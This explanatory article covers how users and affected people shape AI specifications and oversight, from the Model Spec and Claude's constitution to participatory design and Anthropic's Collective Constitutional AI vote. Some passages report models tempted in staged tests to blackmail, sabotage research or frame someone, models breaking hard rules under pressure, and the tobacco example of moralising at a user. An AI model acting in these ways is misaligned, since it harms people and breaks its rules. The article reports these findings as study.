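# How users and affected people shape AI rules and oversight

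## What public input into AI means

Public input into AI is the practice of asking people outside a development team how an AI system should behave and how it should be overseen. These people include users, who operate or talk to the system, and affected parties, who feel its effects whether or not they use it. Input is any view, ranking, report or complaint they give to decision-makers, such as a survey answer, a vote on a principle or a note that the system got something wrong. The decision-makers are mainly developers, which build and train AI systems, and deployers, such as hospitals, employers and benefits offices, which put them to use. Public bodies that set rules for both also ask for input.

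### Specifications

Much of this input concerns a specification, a written statement of how an AI system should behave. A specification can be as short as a hospital's list of design requirements. The two best-known examples are much longer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the Model Spec, and Anthropic wrote a constitution for its model Claude.

The two companies took different approaches. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking of instructions by authority. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone, so no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. Users can change a larger set of defaults. For example, the model avoids abuse by default, but a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one. Short examples show how the rules apply. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one,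 and it would violate the rules by first making the user justify the venture ethically. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains values and leaves the model to apply them with judgment.

OpenAI's staff wrote their document mainly for human readers. Anthropic's staff wrote theirs mainly for Claude, and Askell and colleagues warn that they put precision ahead of accessibility. This difference matters when a company invites people to comment. Members of the public can read OpenAI's tobacco example and say that the company drew the line in the wrong place. They would find it harder to identify what they object to in a description of good character, and Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules make violations easier to spot.

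### From a written principle to a model's behaviour

The first step in making AI rules is drafting, and company insiders do most of it. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the result. Anthropic took feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to its *Claude's new constitution*.

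A written principle has no effect on a model until someone turns it into training material. In the original method, which Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* described in 2023, the model first used the written principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a research paper from November 2026, uses a compact modern version of that stage. Another model checks each answer against the constitution, and its verdict is the reward.

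*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to turn a text into training examples. The Anthropic team split the constitution into sections. For each section, a model invented situations in which a user wants help with a difficult, fairly high-stakes problem, wrote the user's question, and then reviewed and improved it. The model then drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and measured how often it misbehaved in staged scenarios that tempted it towards blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The rate was about 1% with all the steps in place and 19% without the final rewrite.

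That is a large effect, though the experiment does not separate the influence of the text from the benefit of a second draft. Another of the team's results is more relevant to what the public might usefully contribute. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. If this holds more widely, a developer can do more with a principle and the reasons for it than with a vote count alone.

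Someone then has to test whether the training worked. OpenAI wrote scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as it could, and it reports that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, though a small part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules. A company's model may still break rules in the company's own specification. In a harsher outside test, *BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break the Model Spec's hard rules. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, violated 31.7%, while two models whose makers had no hand in the document violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

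OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training lags behind changes to the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes in new situations. Staff change the training or the text when tests, new products or public complaints show a problem.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a trained model to a judge who works from general rules and past cases, using each to help interpret the other. On this view, people can shape a specification by ruling on examples, without writing any principles.

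### Oversight

Oversight means checking how a system behaves and being able to correct, restrict or stop it. It lets people detect and act on departures from the specification, which sets out how the system should behave. Askell and colleagues argue that oversight is needed even with a good specification, because training is imperfect and a model may come out with harmful values or mistaken views, which people need to be able to find and correct before they spread.

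The public can give input into an AI system's specification, such as "Nobody should rank lower because of a year spent caring for a parent," or into its oversight, such as "Your system ranked me lower because of that year; look at it again." Input of the second kind can come only after launch. *Participatory AI* (2025) notes that nobody designs an AI system once and for all, because data and use keep shaping it, so a developer that consults the public only once, at the drafting stage, will miss whatever comes later.

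### Users and affected parties: a hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applications. The firm that built it is the developer, and the employer is the deployer. The users are the recruiters, who use the ranking to decide whom to call. The affected parties are the applicants, most of whom never see the software and may not know it exists.

Recruiters and applicants could both give useful feedback on the hiring tool, but about different things. Recruiters want a short list quickly, with few unsuitable candidates on it. Applicants want the software to read a foreign degree correctly, and want a person to check if it doesn't. Recruiters can also act on the mistakes they notice, by skipping a candidate or choosing one from further down the list, while a rejected applicant only gets an email. If the developer gathers feedback through a button on the recruiters' screen, it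 will hear about slow loading times and irrelevant candidates, but not from qualified applicants whom the software ranked too low, because they don't use that screen.

The same division applies to general-purpose models. Askell and colleagues use the word "principals" for the businesses and users whose instructions Claude should give weight to, as distinct from third parties, whose interests Claude should consider. When a recruiter pastes a CV into Claude and asks for an assessment, the applicant is a third party, so Claude should consider her interests even though she gives it no instructions.

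### Why ask at all

The oldest reason for public input is that people have a claim to a say in what happens to them. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". It traces the modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Many recent theorists extend the principle to companies, which is essential for AI because companies write the specifications.

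The all-affected interests principle holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half-seriously, that he should have a vote in United States elections because of their effects on his country. The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that the principle, followed to its logical conclusion, would give everybody a vote on everything. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, limits the interests that count to those in developing and governing one's own life. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger a person's claim to a say. By that measure, a job applicant screened by AI has a strong claim, while someone irritated by a chatbot's tone has hardly any.

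In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that being affected by a decision entitles people to help make it. In her counterexample, candidates for a university post are probably the people most affected by the choice, yet it would be absurd to let them help make it. She separates who should decide from how they should decide, and thinks being affected bears more on the second question. Even on that question, she argues, a hiring committee owes candidates professional and fair treatment but no further regard for their interests.

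Her example is convincing about a single appointment. A ranking tool's specification is a different kind of decision because it determines how an employer will treat thousands of applicants, and people disagree about what counts as fair treatment. Applicants can have a claim to be heard on that question without having a claim to choose who gets the job.

It is still hard in practice to determine who the affected parties are. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists among its open questions how to identify the people with a stake at each stage of building a system, and how much weight to give each of them. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes issuing an open invitation and letting affected parties identify themselves. This would work reasonably well for a tool that everyone knows about, but applicants who don't know that software ranked them will not come forward.

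A second reason to ask the public is that people know things developers do not. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, borrow the point from Jane Jacobs, who wrote in the 1960s that planners wrecked neighbourhoods by ignoring what residents knew about them. *Which Humans?* (2025) applies it to software that caseworkers at child-welfare agencies use to place children and flag risks. It warns that leaving caseworkers, foster children and foster families out of the design can produce decisions that harm the children and drive caseworkers from the job. Unlike the first argument, that people have a claim to a say, this one depends on people knowing something that the developer cannot learn more easily elsewhere.

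The third reason is that people are supposed to accept decisions more readily when they had a part in them. The support for this is thinner. Mushkani and colleagues argue that participation brings legitimacy and trust, but their position paper rests on democratic theory and a review of nine cases. Valentini grants that wider involvement in a university appointment gives more people a sense of ownership over the result, but adds that in a large, divided department it may only worsen the disagreement. Acceptance is also especially useful to a developer with a poor product, because people may accept a bad tool if they were consulted about it.

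### Being asked, having influence, having standing

Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Those users gave input, but they had influence only if their answers changed something. Public input had some influence in two other projects. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec and changed the text where they disagreed with it, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). In its earlier Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had voted on. In each case, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

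Standing is a recognised position from which a person can demand to be heard, to be given reasons and to have errors corrected. (Lawyers also use the word more narrowly, for the right to bring a case.) An employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants might survey last year's applicants, which is asking. It might drop a feature that scored video interviews because applicants hated it, which is influence. A rejected applicant has standing if she can require the employer to explain her ranking, have a person review it and correct a misread degree, and if someone can enforce that duty. A survey does not give her standing, because the employer can cancel it whenever it likes. Standing does not guarantee influence, since the reviewer may still reject her.

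Mushkani and colleagues would consider even rights to an explanation or a correction too little, because these only let one person contest one result. They want communities to have power over what a system is for and which risks are acceptable. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which climbs from manipulation through informing and consultation to citizen control, and they place most AI practice at informing and consultation at best. They use "participation-washing" to describe inviting people in with no intention of sharing decisions. An essay in Lawfare makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution, arguing that the company overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model really lies. Publishing a specification lets outsiders criticise it but gives them no control over the people who edit it.

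### Approving what one cannot assess

All three reasons for asking run into the same difficulty, which is that most people have no way to check a system's competence, meaning how reliably it does the task they trust it with. A job applicant sees only her own result. The recruiter sees more results, but learns only how the people the firm hired turned out, not how the rejected applicants would have done. Insiders have limits too. OpenAI concedes that nobody can hold a model's full set of behaviours, its training and the consequences in their head. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* favours developers publishing more evidence that their models follow their specifications, but cautions that companies may not follow the procedures they describe, outsiders may struggle to interpret the results, and some information is too sensitive to release.

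Democratic theorists have long asked how much knowledge and rationality a person needs in order to take part, a question that Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, separates from the question of whom to include. In the case of the hiring tool, any applicant can say whether a career break should count against a candidate. But however intelligent applicants are, they lack the evidence to judge whether the software's top ten really are better than its next fifty, which is a factual matter. A consultation that asks "Do you support the use of this tool to make hiring fairer?" combines a question about values with a question of fact. People who answer yes have expressed their values and taken the factual claim on trust, so their support gives an employer no evidence that the tool works.

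*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* also states in its conclusion that methods for giving non-experts a meaningful part in technically complex decisions "remain to be developed". *Deciding how to respond* proposes interpreters who can explain the technical side of a system to affected parties and put those parties' concerns into terms the system's developers can use. Interpreters may well help, but an applicant who cannot check the software cannot easily check an interpreter's account of it either, so much depends on who chooses and pays the interpreter.

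## Designing a system with the people it will serve or judge

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be subject to it. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1960s and 1970s, where workers helped plan their own jobs and surroundings. Ordinary user research tests whether customers can use a product. Participatory design grew out of labour organising and also had a political aim, as Delgado, Madaio and colleagues explain in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Its practitioners wanted to even out the power between the people who design a technology and those who have to live with it.

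Researchers later applied the method to healthcare, robotics and AI. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen without it. Boston tried to reduce racial disparities with software that set school start times, but the software's makers overlooked constraints that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the software.

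### How a project runs

To design the hiring tool with recruiters and applicants, the developer first has to find them. Recruiters are easy to reach because they work for the developer's customers, but rejected applicants have no reason to stay in touch. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found the same imbalance in 37 AI projects, which mostly recruited people who would operate the system or who supplied and labelled its data. They also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts, whereas a citizens' assembly picks its members at random. One researcher regretted leaving out a group because the paperwork to include it might have added years to the study.

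Leaving people out of a system's design can do harm that nobody on the team notices. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) reports that technically minded volunteers on Wikipedia built bots to undo vandalism, and that the bots ended up discouraging new contributors. These newcomers had no part in designing the bots.

The developer also decides which choices participants can influence. Applicants might get a say over the wording of the rejection email, whether a career break counts against anyone, or whether software should rank people at all. Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels of involvement. A developer can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing options drawn up by others, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process and decide its outcome. A project can involve people at different levels on different matters, so an outsider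 learns very little from a developer's statement that it involved applicants.

Next the team has to find out what participants want, through interviews, role-play, storyboards or reactions to specific cases, and turn the answers into requirements that someone can test. "Be fair to carers" is hard to test, so the team might instead write "a year spent caring for a parent must not lower a ranking". *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes a project in which researchers are building the test itself with the community. They work with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who respond to harm by working with the people involved instead of relying on punishment. The researchers asked these practitioners what they would be comfortable using AI for and are writing the evaluation around their answers. They plan to try increasingly complex language models and choose the simplest one that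 meets the community's demands.

Participants rarely know everything they want until they see a working version. A recruiter may ask for a shorter list of candidates, get one, and only then notice that it contains no career changers. Prototypes reveal such problems while they are still easy to fix. The last step is to tell participants what the team built, what it left out and why. They can then correct misunderstandings, but Lee and colleagues note that organisers of public participation tend to neglect this step.

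### WeBuildAI: a rule for sharing out food

Lee and colleagues describe a project that built participants' views into an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

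The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, so someone had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need. The researchers put that question to 23 participants over a year: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. They had drawn eight factors from earlier interviews, all of which people thought relevant and the researchers could find reliable data for. These included travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.

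Each participant then made pairwise comparisons. A screen showed two imaginary organisations, and the participant chose which one should get the food. After 40 to 50 choices, software estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor. The model gives an organisation a score for each participant:

score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + … and so on for the other factors

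The model allows for inconsistent choices. The further apart two scores are, the higher the probability it assigns to the person choosing the higher one, and training adjusts the weights to best fit the person's choices.

For example, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the model of one volunteer's choices currently gives poverty a weight of +3 and travel time a weight of −2. A distant pantry with values of 0.8 for poverty and 0.9 for travel time scores 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. A nearby pantry with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The model therefore predicts that she is slightly more likely to choose the nearby pantry. If she picks the distant one, training raises the weight on poverty and reduces the penalty for travel time.

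Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the fifteen people who compared the two versions, ten preferred the model trained on their choices. One man kept his handwritten rule, even though it predicted 76% of his answers to new comparisons and the trained model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. A staff member's handwritten rule favoured poorer areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives, and she decided that the trained model was more realistic. The way a developer asks people for their preferences can therefore change what it records, and a developer that uses only one method won't notice the difference.

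### Combining the models with a Borda count

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins. Here is an invented example with three voters and three options.

| Whose model | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
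|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Charity employee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Each option has one first-place ranking, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The Borda count selects the shelter, which no model ranked last.

In the real project, some votes counted more than others, and all but one of the participants thought they should. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the most because they thought staff knew the whole operation best. Only three employees took part, so each employee's model had about 15% of the voting power, roughly five times as much as the model of one recipient organisation. Although the participants chose these weights, the charity kept nearly half the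 say over its own software.

People can try to game a Borda count by ranking a strong rival last. Lee and colleagues think this would be very hard in their system, because each participant shapes a model that votes on many unpredictable donations instead of voting on each donation directly. They had not yet tested this in practice. A dispatcher also made the final decision, choosing from the top twelve organisations on a screen that showed how each group's models had ranked them.

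### What the trial found

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all. The index was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the algorithm. The half of the organisations that received least went from about 5% of donations to about 20%. The food also went to somewhat poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

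This is good evidence that fairness and efficiency conflicted less than the charity had feared, but weaker evidence that participation helped. Picking recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, so almost any method that broke the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly. A rule written by the staff alone might have done as well as the collective one, but the researchers didn't test one. The trial was also a simulation that didn't include dispatchers overruling the software or volunteers turning down drives.

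Participation changed what people knew about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not. One employee said that the charity mostly heard from people who complained. All the participants said that involving several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, although one volunteer's trust in the charity then fell when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

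The people who eat the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested they knew little about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues planned a later version that would include the people who eat the food.

### Two projects from 2025

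*WeBuildAI* needed researchers to train a model of each person. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a simpler way for citizens to shape a rule for allocating money to local projects. Before the algorithm runs, a committee of citizens defines the fields in which it wants projects to have an effect. Those fields become settings in the algorithm and help determine which projects it can fund.

Large language models let participants edit a system directly, because plain written instructions can change how a chatbot behaves. Kuo and colleagues built Botender for online communities that want to design their own bots. A member proposes a change, others edit the instructions, and the group adopts the new version once enough members agree. Without help, people tend to perfect the instructions for the one situation they have in mind and miss what the change does in other situations. Botender therefore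 generates test conversations that are likely to expose a gap in the instructions or a disagreement in the group, and members vote on how the bot handled them.

In an online experiment, participants found these conversations better than ordinary test cases at revealing possible improvements and differences of opinion. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used Botender for five days and adapted bots to their own norms. Five days is too short to show whether people keep maintaining a bot once the novelty wears off. Discord members are also an unusually favourable test group, because they see what the bot does every day and can tell when it annoys them.

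### How much participants get to decide

Most projects give participants far less control than these. Delgado and colleagues read 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80 projects. They could influence the model itself in only eight, for example by saying what information it should use or where a cut-off should lie. The number that involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose was also eight. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Only 18 projects went back to the same people more than once, and only three involved community members from start to finish. If the hiring tool followed this pattern, applicants might help to word its explanation of a ranking without affecting how it ranks anyone.

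None of the projects let participants decide against using AI. The way the researchers chose their sample partly explains this, because when a community rejects AI at the start, there is no AI project to write a paper about.

The researchers who ran the projects often wanted to do more. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of them, who described company targets, publication deadlines and funding that ran out before relationships could form. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one said, and argued that this was better than nothing. Two hours may be better than nothing if that is enough to catch a serious mistake, but it also makes participation-washing easy, since a company can then describe its product as participatory.

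*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer review, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded the stages at which people took part. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects and had a role in governance in 72, but they took part in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. The 85 projects don't necessarily show an advance on the eight that Delgado and colleagues found, because the two reviews sampled differently. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and left out those that merely tested a product on users. He also warns that the catalogue isn't a census, and it leans towards projects with English or German websites. Across the reviews, participants seldom worked on the model itself.

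A well-designed system can also fall out of use. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. The researchers had moved to other universities, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data and the algorithm no longer fitted. One interviewee pointed out that there is little money for maintenance. Some partners still gained funding or better data from the work, but people who spend months on a design project probably expect the system to be used.

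### Why general-purpose models are harder

The 412 Food Rescue algorithm made one kind of decision, using eight factors, for a few hundred organisations in one area. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, may help with homework and also summarise medical records. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, so there is no fixed set of factors to weight or short list of options to rank. Even for narrower systems, Lee and colleagues say their method would need more research before it could handle hundreds of factors.

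*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that foundation models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model that is supposed to work almost everywhere. Participatory design relies on what people know about their own surroundings. The paper gives the example of a high-school teacher asked whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more in a language model. She could say much more about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom.

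The affected population is also too large and scattered to bring into a workshop. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) points out that as systems grow, more people have a stake in them but no direct relationship with them. A developer could recruit a thousand people from dozens of countries and still have nobody who knows how a particular benefits office treats its claimants.

This problem is worse because by the time a school or hospital considers a model, the developer has already chosen the data, trained the model and settled its general behaviour. Suresh and colleagues add that companies have little reason to share those decisions, since they answer mainly to shareholders and resist liability for what customers do with their products. They don't think a change of ownership would solve the problem, because a government or charity that built one model for everybody would also be deciding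 centrally for places it knew little about.

The argument is strongest on timing and numbers. Developers can make the questions less abstract by asking people to judge examples, but that doesn't give the teacher any say over the training data or whether the company should build the model.

### Designing the local use instead

Suresh and colleagues reply to their own objection by moving most of the participation closer to where people use the model. They propose a middle layer for a whole field, such as healthcare or journalism, and a top layer for a particular use in a particular place. Their hypothetical clinical example is software that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. In the middle layer, patient organisations could pool recordings of accents and dialects that such software handles badly, so that each clinic doesn't have to collect the same ones. They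 could use the recordings to adapt a shared model, and decide which errors to test for. Each clinic could then add tests for its own patients, or decide with them not to use the software.

Organisations in the same field could also work together to put pressure on developers. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newsrooms and their unions could jointly license their writing to AI companies, since a writer acting alone is unlikely to change how a company collects data.

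Some deployers already ask their own communities about the rules for using general-purpose AI. The University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass* (2026) describes how 680 students in Finland volunteered to discuss AI in their studies, in more than 80 small groups in April 2026. The university plans to use the results to develop its AI guidelines. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (2026) reports that six universities have let students help make their rules. A university can decide when students may use a chatbot and whether teachers may use one to mark students' work, although it can't retrain the chatbot itself.

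An employer could do something similar if its hiring tool ran on a general-purpose model. It could work with recruiters and past applicants to write the instructions for reading a CV, build a set of test CVs with foreign degrees and career breaks, and require a person to look at every application before a rejection goes out. Suresh and colleagues accept that an adapted model inherits the biases of the model it is built on. The group could not change what that model learned in training, but it could test for those biases and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model. The applicants in the group could stop the use of a failing tool only if the employer had agreed beforehand to give them that power.

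## Turning public statements and votes into principles for a model

A general-purpose model has too many users to gather in a workshop, but a developer can ask a sample of the public to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals, then train a model on the result. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways of gathering public input into AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first large language model trained on principles from a public process. They also trained a matching model on Anthropic's own principles, so comparing the two shows how much a model changes when different people write its rules.

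### Recruiting people and collecting statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this screen, people sent in spam and off-topic remarks. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it could exclude people who are affected by AI but don't follow news about it, such as job applicants ranked by a hiring tool.

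Participants then used Polis, an open-source website that shows users one short statement at a time. Users click "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform used Polis for a public discussion of how to regulate Uber (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). For the AI project, the researchers required people to vote on 30 statements before writing one of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

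The researchers also wrote 21 seed statements as examples, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because only the first few voters were likely to see them, but the finished text suggests a larger effect. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both constitutions in full, and at least nine of the 21 seeds appear in the public one, either alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" is in both documents word for word. Participants did vote for these statements, but some of the agreement between the public and the company comes from text the company had already written.

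Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but their totals give 38 per person and 34 per statement. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements without Anthropic and kept 275, about a quarter, after removing duplicates, gibberish, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant or impossible to train into a model. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. It also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record.

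These decisions make sense if the only aim is to write training principles. But views on who should have access to AI are also public input, and this process did not use them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into governance.

### Scoring agreement across groups

To choose among 275 statements, Polis first looks for groups of like-minded voters, and then for statements that all the groups support. It does this because, in a simple vote count, a large group that votes together could outvote a small one on every statement.

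Small and colleagues explain how the software finds the groups. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with that statement's average vote. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduces each person's row to a point on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the participants into between two and five groups, using the number that separates them most clearly, which was two for Anthropic's participants.

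Polis then gives each statement a score for group-informed consensus:

agreement rate in a group = (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

group-informed consensus = rate in group 1 × rate in group 2 × … and so on for every group

Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. A statement whose only vote is in favour gets a rate of 2/3 instead of 1, and a statement with no votes gets 1/2.

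Suppose there are two groups, of 300 and 100 people, and everybody votes on both of these statements.

| | Agree in large group (300) | Agree in small group (100) | Total agreeing | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 285 | 30 | 315 | 286/302 × 31/102 ≈ 0.29 |
| Statement B | 225 | 75 | 300 | 226/302 × 76/102 ≈ 0.56 |

Statement A wins a simple count by 15 votes, but Statement B's score is almost twice as high because three-quarters of each group support it, while most of the small group don't support A. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the nonprofit behind Polis, notes that even one small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it. If all 100 people in the small group rejected a statement, its score could not exceed 0.01.

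The score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division of the participants, because people who agree about free speech may disagree about privacy. They also show that multiplying the rates can favour lopsided support. In the example above, a statement backed by 200 people in the large group and all 100 in the small one would have the same 300 supporters as B but score 0.66.

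An alternative to Polis's ranking method uses each statement to divide people into two groups. To score a statement about privacy, the software splits people into those who approve of some other statement and those who don't, then checks how the privacy statement does in each group. It repeats this for all the other statements and averages the results. In tests on real votes, the resulting rankings were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. That would have been useful to Anthropic, whose participants each voted on a small fraction of the statements.

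Outsiders may also struggle to check the groups. Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse* and found that the groups Polis exports can't be reproduced from the votes, because the software builds each new map on the previous one. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. Huang and colleagues published the votes and their calculations, so anyone can at least rerun their analysis.

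### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers still had to choose a cut-off score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that length and density. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which with two groups means about 85% support in each. Statement B, with 75% support in each group, would have been excluded. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

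Some of those statements were unpopular, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the two groups, such as the statements that AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seeds, so they had deliberately put the disagreement to the public. Neither statement went into the constitution, which therefore gives a model guidance where most people already agree but none where they differ. This makes the low level of conflict that Huang and colleagues report less reassuring than it sounds, at least for the finished constitution.

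Next, the team merged similar statements by hand, turning ten statements about bias, balance and objectivity into four principles. Anthropic worried that an idea would get extra weight merely because several people had typed it without seeing each other's versions. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the project, says that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice. Nobody voted on the merged wording. A statement's score also stopped mattering once the statement was included, so a principle that almost everyone supported counted the same as one that barely passed.

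The last step was to reword the statements for training, in which a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The rewording also turned prohibitions into comparisons. Participants had said that AI should never control humans, but the resulting principle was to choose the response that is "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". If both answers are domineering, the grader still has to pick one, and training rewards the one it picks.

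The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. After labelling each principle by hand, the researchers estimated that the two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles on medical advice or keeping answers suitable for children.

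Some public principles, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", are too vague to guide anyone. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements in Polis conversations were not more likely to win support from both opinion groups. This is some evidence against the explanation that consensus scores favour vague statements because people who disagree can all support them. The vagueness may instead come from asking people to write rules without showing them what a model does. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the statements with each other.

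### Comparing the two models

The team trained two small models, Public and Standard, with the same data, settings and random seeds but different constitutions, so that the comparison would isolate the constitutions' effect. The training took a lot of adjustment. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, because the training data rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness, and the team had to reduce the weight on harmlessness. The team also trained both models on the same set of user prompts. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake", because some public principles had little to do with those prompts and so had little chance to affect the training.

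| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0 | 22 |

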